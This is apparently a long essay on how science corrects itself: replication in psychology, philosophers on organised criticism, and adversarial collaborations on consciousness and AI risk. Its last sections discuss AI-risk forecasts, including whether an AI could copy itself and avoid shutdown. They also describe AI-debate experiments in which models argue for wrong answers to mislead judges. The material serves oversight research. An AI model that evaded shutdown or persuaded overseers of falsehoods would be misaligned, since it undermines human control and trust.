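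Some SCORE teams checked papers without collecting new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24 percent of 600 papers. Analysts who reran the original analysis on 143 papers got precisely the published result for 54 percent. In another test, at least five analysts per paper reanalysed the data from 100 papers, each choosing their own reasonable method, and 74 percent of these reanalyses led to the original conclusion.

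### How a field can publish false results without cheating

Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If the power is 50 percent, the psychologists will find 50 of the 100 true effects. They will also get significant results for 5 percent of the 900 false hypotheses, which is 45. So 45 of their 95 significant results, or 47 percent, are false, although nobody has broken a rule.

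In general, if *b* is the share of tested hypotheses that are true and *w* is the power, the share of significant results that are false is

0.05(1 − *b*) / (0.05(1 − *b*) + *bw*)

If half of the hypotheses had been true, the share of findings that were wrong would have been only 9 percent. Readers therefore can't work out how many published findings are wrong from the 5 percent standard alone, because the number also depends on how plausible the hypotheses were before they were tested.

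If other teams repeated all 95 positive studies with 90 percent power, they would confirm about 46 of them. That is close to SCORE's rate, but many other combinations of *b* and *w* would also produce it, so the match doesn't show that only a tenth of psychologists' hypotheses are true.

Selective reporting makes the problem worse. In the example, 905 studies found nothing significant, and journals seldom accept such studies. More than 90 percent of published psychology studies report positive findings, according to *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*. If journals published everything, a rate that high would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to have high statistical power, which the replications make very hard to believe. The same bias can arise even when every researcher is honest. If twenty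 laboratories test the same false hypothesis, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets a significant result, and that laboratory is the one likely to publish.

A single researcher can also measure five outcomes and report only those that are significant. If the outcomes are independent, a false hypothesis has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, chance of yielding at least one significant result. The 900 false hypotheses would then give about 204 positive results instead of 45. Even if the researchers also detected all 100 true effects, two thirds of their positive findings would be false. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn used this kind of flexibility to "show" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students about a year and a half younger.

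Selection exaggerates real effects too. With 54 participants, about the typical number in the studies the 2015 project repeated, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.27 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, every significant result overstates it.

Peer reviewers can do little about this. A reviewer sees a significant result and an argument for it, but not the four outcomes the researcher left out or the nineteen laboratories that found nothing. She can reject the paper, but she lacks the information she would need to find its main weakness.

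### What a failed replication shows

Critics of the 2015 project said that its replications were too small. The project put their average power at 92 percent, but it assumed that the original effects were as large as reported. A replication with 68 participants, about the typical number, would detect a correlation of 0.4 about 93 percent of the time, but a correlation of 0.2 only 37 percent of the time. Some of the failed replications therefore probably tested real effects that the original studies had overestimated.

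This is a good reason not to call those effects zero, but it doesn't defend the original studies, which were usually even smaller. The criticism also applies much less to SCORE, because a study with 545 participants would detect even half of SCORE's typical original effect about 83 percent of the time. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, finds that one original study and one replication often can't settle whether a finding has replicated. But when he used methods that correct for bias to combine each of SCORE's pairs of studies, the estimates were much closer to the replications' results. Depending on the method, between 59 and 81 percent of the pairs still gave evidence of some effect. So for many findings, the effect most likely exists but is much weaker than readers had thought.

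A second criticism was that the teams had changed the experiments. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues complained in 2016 that a study asking Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service had become one asking Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. More generally, defenders of the original findings appealed to hidden moderators, unnoticed differences between two studies that change the result. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* notes that the American Psychological Association was among those who raised this possibility.

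Hidden moderators surely exist, but someone can invoke one to excuse any failed replication. The Many Labs 5 project tested the idea more fairly. It repeated ten of the 2015 replications whose plans the original authors had doubted, using both the old plans and versions revised after expert review, with many more participants. The revised versions did hardly better than the old ones, and the typical effect was close to zero in both. Researchers can avoid some of these arguments if opponents agree beforehand what each result would mean, as in the adversarial collaborations the next section describes.

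Tyner and colleagues point out that a successful replication can also mislead, because it may share a faulty measure with the original study. French physicists reported many successful replications of the N-ray findings, but N-rays do not exist.

### Merton and Popper on organised criticism

The American sociologist Robert Merton thought that science depended more on its institutions than on the virtue of scientists. In a 1942 essay he described four norms of science. One was organised scepticism, the practice of holding no claim above scrutiny. Another was disinterestedness, which he thought science could maintain even if scientists were as ambitious and partisan as anybody, because other scientists would check what they published.

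Karl Popper, a philosopher who held that scientists should try to refute their theories, made a similar argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He imagined Robinson Crusoe alone on his island with laboratories and observatories, writing papers that happen to agree with accepted science. Popper denied that this would be science in the full sense, because nobody but Crusoe could check his results. Astronomers, for example, discovered by comparing their observations that they differ slightly in how quickly they react to what they see, which Crusoe could hardly have discovered about himself. Popper concluded that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", and that any impartiality individual scientists have results from that objectivity.

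Popper's argument resembles Peirce's case against Descartes, and it has the advantage of not requiring scientists to be unusually virtuous. But it works only if somebody checks the claims. Most psychologists in 2008 would have endorsed organised scepticism, yet they gained little by repeating a colleague's experiment. They also worked in a community, but whole groups of them shared habits that none of them questioned.

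### Longino's norms and the shared assumption

The philosopher Helen Longino focuses mainly on what a whole community takes for granted. In her view, data alone don't determine which hypothesis they support. Scientists connect data to hypotheses with background assumptions, and a person can hardly criticise an assumption that everyone she talks to shares.

Her own example, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), is research on human evolution. In the 1960s, many anthropologists supposed that early humans came to make tools, walk upright and cooperate because men hunted. On this account, chipped stones are evidence of men killing and butchering animals. In the 1970s, anthropologists including Sally Slocum, Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman proposed that women had driven many of the same changes by gathering food, especially while pregnant or feeding infants. They could read the same stones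 as tools for preparing plants, and add that the earliest tools were probably sticks and baskets, which would have rotted away.

The stones had not changed, but until the rival account appeared, few researchers had noticed that they were assuming men's activities were the ones that mattered. Once they noticed the assumption, they could look for evidence about it. In 1981 Lawrence Keeley and Nicholas Toth used a microscope to examine stone tools about 1.5 million years old and found that some had cut meat, while others had cut wood or soft plants. Their findings are progress on what the tools were for, though a scratch on a stone can't show whether a man or a woman was holding it.

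Longino doesn't conclude that scientists should have no assumptions, since they couldn't interpret any data without them. She asks what a community needs if criticism is to reach its assumptions. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), gives four norms:

- Venues: the community has recognised places for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Uptake: its beliefs change over time in response to criticism, so that it does more than tolerate dissent.
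- Public standards: critics and defenders can appeal to shared standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- Tempered equality of authority: agreement does not come from power or from shutting out relevant perspectives, although people need not have equal authority on every subject.

### Psychology before and after its reforms

By these norms, psychology before about 2011 had plenty of journals and conferences but few venues for the criticism it most needed. When Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French failed to repeat one of Bem's experiments, the journal that had published Bem rejected their paper because it did not publish replications, though it did print another team's failed replications the following year. The lack of venues also kept useful doubts private. In SCORE, groups of people predicted which claims would replicate and were right more than three quarters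 of the time, according to the Center for Open Science, so researchers may often have had suspicions they never published.

Psychology did worse on uptake, because it tolerated criticism without learning from it. In 1962 Jacob Cohen showed that studies in a leading psychology journal had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Psychologists read, praised and cited his work, but when Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer examined the same journal in 1989, they found that statistical power had not improved.

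Psychologists had a public standard, the 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. But it applied to the result reported in the paper, and no rule required authors to say how many other results they had looked at.

As for equality of authority, some psychologists thought that a failed replication mostly showed the replicator's lack of skill. Jason Mitchell, a Harvard psychologist, gave roughly this reason in 2014 when he argued that failed replications had no scientific value. The Open Science Collaboration found that the experience of the original and replicating teams did little to predict whether a replication would succeed, and that the strength of the original evidence was a better predictor.

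The main reforms let critics see more of what researchers planned and found. In preregistration, researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they look at the data, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. A journal that offers Registered Reports reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens reported in 2021 that the first hypothesis was supported in 44 percent of Registered Reports, compared with 96 percent of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

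Data sharing also lets critics check the calculations. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) describe how 67 teams tried to reproduce the results of 64 articles that a leading journal published in 2024 and 2025. The final datasets were fully available about three quarters of the time. The teams could fully reproduce 58 percent of the articles when they started from these datasets, but only 28 percent when they started from the raw data. Critics can now examine the last steps of many analyses, but the earlier steps, such as deciding whom to exclude, are still hard to follow.

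The reformers' own work has also failed a check. In 2023 a group including Brian Nosek, a leader of both the 2015 project and SCORE, reported that new findings replicated well when researchers used rigorous methods such as preregistration. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the group had not preregistered the analysis behind its main claim, although the paper said it had. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. The retraction embarrassed the group, but it is what venues, uptake and tempered equality should produce, since two critics used a public standard against some of its leading promoters.

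In the worked example, preregistration could cut the share of false findings only from two thirds to 47 percent, by stopping researchers from choosing among five outcomes. Raising the power to 90 percent as well would cut it to a third. To lower it much further, psychologists would have to test more plausible hypotheses, demand stronger evidence or replicate findings before relying on them. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* accepts that the crisis is real but opposes the badges that journals award for preregistration. Campbell's law holds that people start to game a measure once rewards depend on it, as researchers had done with the 5 percent threshold. They could do the same with badges by registering plans too vague to rule anything out.

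### Objections to Longino

Longino says agreement can count as knowledge if the community that reaches it meets her norms. Two communities with different standards might both meet those norms and still disagree, which looks like relativism. The philosopher Sharyn Clough argued in 1998 that Longino's account leaves theories disconnected from the world.

Longino's defenders reply that she treats observations and experiments as the firmest grounds for judging a theory. Background assumptions affect what people take the data to show, but critics can expose and dispute those assumptions. The replication projects support this reply. Psychologists could have agreed on any threshold, but their agreement couldn't make people who held a warm pack judge others differently. The reply is weaker when two theories fit all the available data, as the two accounts of the stone tools did for a while. In such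 cases it seems better to read Longino's four norms as conditions for justified belief, not for truth, because a community could meet all of them and still be wrong.

Another complaint is that "tempered" equality leaves open who is qualified to criticise. In *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, Sample (2023) argues that every theory of knowledge excludes some people and that Longino's rests on a form of political liberalism. He mentions people who promoted hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and resented the preference for randomised trials over anecdotes. They could say that the public standards had shut them out before the discussion began.

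Longino says a community must attend only to criticisms that bear on its goals, as its public standards define them. This lets people judge the criticism instead of the critic's credentials. In 2005, for instance, two researchers claimed that people flourish when they have more than 2.9013 positive emotions for each negative one. Nick Brown, a part-time master's student, suspected that the mathematics was nonsense. He recruited the physicist Alan Sokal and the psychologist Harris Friedman, and their critique led one of the two researchers to withdraw the mathematical model in 2013. Brown had few qualifications, but anyone with the right training could check his objection. The hydroxychloroquine campaigners could likewise have argued that randomised trials were missing something, as some critics of medical trials have done successfully. But Longino gives no rule for deciding when an outsider's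 objection to the standards is good enough, and insiders will usually decide.

If all relevant perspectives deserve a hearing, the doubts that tobacco and oil companies pay for may seem to deserve one too. Longino's defenders answer that her norms also apply to critics, so someone who keeps repeating an objection without responding to the answers it has received is failing at uptake. This seems right, and it has the advantage that nobody has to prove a critic's motives. But researchers still have to answer each new objection once, however many a company pays for.

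Taking criticism seriously also does not require a community to keep answering it forever. In 1775, after decades of examining perpetual motion machines that did not work, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer consider them. Some people called this tyranny, but the Academy had a public record of the failures, and an inventor could still have answered it by building a machine that ran.

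## Opponents who design a test together: consciousness and AI risk

When a replication fails, the original researchers can say that the new team changed something important. They may be right, but by then they know which result they have to explain away. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Both sides therefore have to raise their objections to the method before anyone knows which side those objections will help.

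The psychologists Miriam Erez and Gary Latham ran an early adversarial collaboration in the 1980s. Erez had found that people are more committed to a goal if they helped to set it, and Latham had found that it made no difference. With their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, they compared their methods and designed four experiments together. Much of the conflict came from the instructions. Latham's experimenters had given people reasons for the goal, while Erez's had simply announced it. Daniel Kahneman, who didn't know about their work, developed a similar procedure about ten years later and popularized the name.

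The rivals first look for a question on which their theories make different predictions. Each side writes down what it expects to happen and what would count against its theory, and the group preregisters both. People with no stake in either theory then collect and analyse the data. The group publishes the results whichever theory they support, and each side adds its own interpretation.

### Two theories of consciousness

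Neuroscientists have many theories about how the brain produces conscious experience. Anil Seth and Tim Bayne listed 22 in 2022, and two years later Robert Kuhn counted more than 200 on a broader definition, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. Researchers had mostly tested one theory at a time. Itay Yaron and colleagues reviewed 412 experiments in 2022 and found that they could predict which theory a study would support from its methods alone.

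The Cogitate Consortium, a group that began with a meeting in Seattle in 2018, set out to test two of the best-known theories of consciousness against each other. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a single whole. Its supporters think this network is probably at the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Its supporters expect a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, in a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

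*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture faced left, right or forward and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button when they saw particular targets. The researchers analysed the brain's response to the other pictures, which participants saw clearly but didn't have to act on.

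No single instrument accurately measures both where and when brain activity occurs, so the team used three. It scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which locates activity precisely but is slow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which is fast but locates activity less precisely. It recorded the remaining 34, all epilepsy patients, through electrodes already inside their skulls for medical reasons. For the first two groups, the researchers used a third of the data to refine their methods and then tested the predictions on the rest.

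Ferrante and colleagues say that the theories' supporters stayed out of data collection and analysis, but this seems not to have been entirely true. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, ARC-COGITATE's account of who did what, lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as a principal investigator at one of the sites that recorded from epilepsy patients. Other people analysed the recordings, so her role probably matters little, but it shows how hard it is to find enough experts with no stake in the outcome.

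### Which predictions failed

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex: confirmed | In the prefrontal cortex too: confirmed for the kind of picture, mostly not for its orientation |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture stays: confirmed for the kind of picture, not for its orientation | One burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears: only the burst at the start appeared |
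| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture stays: not found | Prefrontal and picture-selective areas, briefly: not found with the agreed measure, found with another |

To answer the question about location, the researchers trained a computer program to tell from brain activity what a person was looking at. With data from the implanted electrodes, the program distinguished faces from objects more than 95 percent of the time from the back of the cortex and about 70 percent of the time from the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The direction a face was looking was also easy to detect at the back. In the prefrontal cortex, only MEG showed any sign of it, with 35 percent accuracy compared with 33 percent for guessing, and that signal may have leaked from elsewhere in the brain. Participants could see which way the faces were looking, so if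 the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, that information should have been there.

The missing burst when the picture disappeared was a worse result for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. The theory's supporters can't easily blame the method, because the same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in other parts of the brain. The screen going blank was also an obvious change in what a person experiences.

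IIT passed the agreed test on duration, although only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. It failed the test on synchrony. Its supporters had predicted that early visual areas would fire in step with areas specialised for faces or objects, at high frequencies, for as long as the person saw the picture. The researchers found only brief synchrony, mostly at low frequencies. This failure is less conclusive than the missing burst, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

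### How the two sides responded

Supporters of IIT wrote that the results corroborated their overall claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony to a shortage of electrodes and suggested that it might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. They also complained that the analysts had selected electrodes more loosely than the preregistered plan allowed. That complaint is fair if accurate, but the suggestion about lower frequencies is the kind of revision that agreeing on a test in advance is meant to expose.

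Workspace supporters think the same data favor their theory. In *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, they say that several analyses validated key predictions, including a burst of brain activity 200 to 800 milliseconds after a picture appears. The window predicted in the *Nature* paper was much narrower, roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds.

After seven years' work, the consortium declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The two sides had agreed on what would count as a failure, but not on how much a failure should lower anyone's confidence. Suppose a workspace supporter had said beforehand that the burst at the end had a 90 percent chance of appearing if her theory was true and a 30 percent chance if it was false. Its absence would be seven times as likely if the theory was false (70 percent against 10),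 so someone who started at even odds should now give the theory one chance in eight. Nobody committed to numbers like these, so supporters could accept every result and stay nearly as confident as before. Ferrante and colleagues say that the field urgently needs a formal way to combine such evidence.

The study also tested where in the brain each theory's mechanism is supposed to be, not the theory's central mathematical or computational idea, which is difficult to test directly. So either side can say the mechanism is somewhere else in the brain and keep the idea. Several theories also make some of the same predictions, so a result can't always single one out. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper looking back on the study, treats this as a reason to worry more about the field's measurements than about the two theories.

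Even so, critics can now point to a definite prediction. Before 2018, a workspace supporter could have said that she never expected a burst when a picture disappears, but she can't say so now because Dehaene agreed to the prediction in advance.

The consortium has since preregistered a second experiment, in which people play a video game while pictures appear in the background, so that they notice some and miss others. It has also released all the data from the first experiment, including the MEG recordings described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so outsiders can redo the analysis. A related collaboration will test the two theories in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues,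 2026) describes the plan, and its authors include supporters of both theories.

### More than a hundred signatures

The consortium first presented its main results in New York in June 2023, and some news reports described IIT as a leading theory or even the winner. Forskning & Framsteg, a Swedish science magazine, reports that the neuroscientist Megan Peters was angry that journalists had ignored dozens of other theories. Her former mentor Hakwan Lau, who works on one of those theories, began drafting a protest. In September 2023 more than 100 academics signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience.

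The letter's signatories mainly argued that the experiment hadn't tested what is distinctive about IIT. On that theory, any system that integrates information in the right way is conscious to some degree, possibly including plants and simple electronic circuits. The signatories thought the pseudoscience label should apply until researchers could test the theory as a whole, not just parts that many other theories share. According to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they also claimed "a duty to protect the public from scientific misinformation".

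A letter like this has some value. Most journalists can't follow IIT's mathematics, and they had been telling readers it was the dominant theory. That is a claim about what experts think, so a long list of experts who disagree is good evidence against it.

But readers can't tell from a list of signatures how many people refused to sign or were never asked. Everyone on the list also endorsed the same text, so their judgments may not be independent. A survey at the field's main conference had found that nearly half of respondents considered IIT "definitely promising" or "probably promising", according to an article by Seth in Nautilus. Together, the letter and the survey suggest that the field was divided, which neither the news reports nor the letter made clear.

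Signatures are much weaker evidence for the charge of pseudoscience itself, because whether a theory is testable depends on its content. The letter was partly right about that content. IIT's successes in the Cogitate study came mainly from predictions about the back of the brain, and Ferrante and colleagues agree that other theories share some of these. But the failed prediction about synchrony was more distinctive to IIT, and by putting it to the test, IIT's supporters did at least some of what scientists are supposed to do. Ferrante and colleagues also say that the central ideas of both theories are hard to test directly, so if this makes IIT pseudoscience, it would seem to make workspace theory pseudoscience too. The signatories could reply that IIT is worse off because a plant can't tell us whether it is conscious, which is a serious objection however many people sign it.

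The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' reasons at greater length. The list of names was still long, and included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* that IIT starts from experience and explains it in testable terms. They said the attacks exposed a crisis in the dominant view that consciousness is a matter of performing the right computations. The New York Times (2025) quoted them as writing that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge and looked for lessons for the whole field.

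The articles helped outsiders more than the letter did, because a reader can examine an argument without counting the people who accept it, as with Arnauld's objection to Descartes. But the letter got journalists' attention, and a careful article by one author might not have.

### People who disagree about AI catastrophe

The consciousness researchers could run experiments with brain scanners. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question that no experiment could settle in time. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that leaves either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

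The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Nine of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote, argued online and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

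| Median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate caused little of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

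Lack of effort and misunderstanding don't explain the gap well, since the participants worked hard and each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately. They also didn't mainly disagree about the next few years. They searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

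A crux can move one person a long way and still not be expected to bring two people much closer together. In the institute's example of a fairly informative crux, a concerned participant starts at 25 percent and thinks that some reassuring event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 25 percent again (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). It has to be, because if she expected the answer to lower her forecast on average, she should lower it now.

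The two sides differed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI had about a 90 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. When the organisers asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the median estimates were close, at 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics.

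The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. Both starting points are reasonable, and two months of conversation is unlikely to change anyone's.

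One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The organisers think this is probably because a trusted colleague who changes her mind must have learned something. But if everyone in a camp is waiting for the others to change their minds, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, for the same reason that agreement among Goldman's followers is.

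### Later scores and common ground

The collaboration is now more than three years old. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presented it in a peer-reviewed journal, but most of the collaboration's short-term questions won't have answers until 2030. The institute has scored some forecasts from a larger tournament it held in 2022. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to a set of AI benchmark results that had come true by September 2025. The experts did better, at about 25 percent, but they also underestimated progress.

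This counts against the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, at least for AI capabilities. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, since someone who misjudges how soon a machine will solve a mathematics problem can still be right that killing everyone is difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself asked how far a group's being right about 2030 should make anyone trust its forecast for 2100.

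Other opponents have tried to write down what they agree on. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Late that year, members of both teams published a joint statement. They agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until somebody built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that companies should be more open about what they are building. Much of the remaining dispute was about whether or when such a system would arrive, and the statement described which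 evidence to watch for.

### Averaging until everyone agrees

The two camps could have compromised instead. The statistician Morris DeGroot described a way to do this in 1974, and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later defended it as a rational way to reach consensus. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012) explain the method in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among everyone in the group, including herself, according to how much she respects their judgment on the question. Everyone then replaces their estimate with the weighted average of all the estimates, and they repeat this step. As long as respect connects everyone in the group, even indirectly, and people keep some weight for themselves, their estimates approach a single number.

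Take one concerned forecaster at 20 percent and one sceptic at 0.12 percent. Each gives the other a weight of 0.1 and keeps 0.9. After one round, the concerned forecaster is at

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 18.01 percent

and the sceptic is at

0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.11 percent.

The gap between them shrinks by a fifth each round. After ten rounds they are about two percentage points apart, and they eventually converge on 10.06 percent, exactly halfway between their starting estimates. If each had given the other a weight of 0.01, they would have converged on the same number more slowly. So two people who each trust themselves nine times as much as their opponent eventually reach the estimate they would have adopted at once under the equal weight view.

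Lehrer argued that anyone who refuses to do this is in effect giving everybody else zero weight, which is dogmatic. His argument has some force. If a sceptic says a colleague is usually right about such things but ignores her completely, he should change either his forecast or his opinion of her.

But Lehrer's argument at most supports averaging once. By the second round, the sceptic's 2.11 percent already includes the concerned forecaster's opinion, so if the concerned forecaster averages again, she partly counts her own view as evidence from somebody else. Wagner and Lehrer suggested that later rounds could weight people differently, first by how well they recognise experts, then by how well they recognise people who recognise experts, and so on. Martini and colleagues reply that nobody could make such judgments beyond the first few levels.

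It is also unclear what a weight of 0.1 means, or why people should combine their estimates by ordinary averaging. If our two forecasters multiplied their figures and took the square root, another accepted way to average, they would agree on about 1.5 percent instead of 10 percent. The model gives no reason to prefer either answer.

Averaging also rewards stubbornness. If A gives B a weight of *a*, and B gives A a weight of *b*, they meet at

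(*b* × A's estimate + *a* × B's estimate) / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose the medians in the 2023 project were the estimates of two people who moved only in response to each other. The concerned person moved about a fifth of the way towards the sceptic, so *a* is about 0.2. The sceptic moved less than a thousandth of the way towards the concerned person, so *b* is about 0.0008. If they had continued at these rates, they would have met at roughly 0.2 percent, close to the sceptic's starting estimate only because the sceptic moved less.

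Martini and colleagues think the model works better for choices such as where friends should eat, when agreeing is part of the aim and there is no true answer. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on how much the forecasters respect each other.

Lehrer held that if people still disagree, they must have failed to share information, to set aside dogmatism or to understand the mathematics. The 2023 participants don't fit this description well, since they shared what they could and many were humble about such distant forecasts. More likely, each side had reasons for giving the other little weight on this question. As Elga's argument about philosophers would suggest, they disagreed about so many connected matters that neither side had good grounds for treating the other as an equally good judge. They may also have been overconfident, and a median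 that moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent after 80 hours of argument is at least a reason to suspect so.

An outsider learns more from the disagreement that remained than she would have from a consensus at 10.06 percent. The disagreement shows that informed people can't yet settle the question with the evidence they have, whereas a consensus would have depended on whom the organisers invited and how much those people respected each other. She also doesn't always need a single figure. One of the sceptics thought that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity as they would to a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high. The median sceptic's estimate was lower still, at 0.12 percent, and whether it justifies the same precautions depends on how burdensome they would be.

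## Experiments with one AI adviser or two opposed ones

The forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 won't know for decades who was right, so nobody can tell whether arguing brought them closer to the truth. To test whether opposed arguments help a listener, researchers need a question with a known answer and a listener who can't work it out alone. Since 2018, AI researchers have run such tests with AI systems as the experts and a person or a weaker AI system as Goldman's layperson.

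Researchers run these experiments because companies train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater can't reliably judge an answer she doesn't understand. If a second system attacks the answer, she may have to understand only the point on which the two disagree.

### The original proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

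Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge has no time to count them, so Alice must also say how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. She then splits it in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. With perfect players and enough rounds, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in a large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, since real AI systems and human judges are far from perfect.

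In another small test, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels, and 88.9 percent when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. The liar had to name its false digit at the start. When it could switch to a different digit along the way, the judge's accuracy dropped to 74.4 percent.

### One adviser or two

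To test whether debate helps, researchers usually compare it with consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer the experimenters have assigned, which may be wrong, and the judge can ask the adviser questions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the first large comparison of one AI adviser with two opposed ones. A judge answered questions about science-fiction stories by choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Only the advisers could read the story. In a debate, two copies of the same AI model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the story. In consultancy, one model argued for one answer. Both formats had the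 same total word limit, and the researchers ran each consultancy twice, once for each answer, so that the single adviser was wrong half the time.

Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time. They reached 78 percent with one adviser and 88 percent with two opposed advisers. For AI judges, the figures were 48, 54 and 76 percent. Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive by having each model write several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. A more persuasive adviser does harm when it defends the wrong answer, but in a debate the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one.

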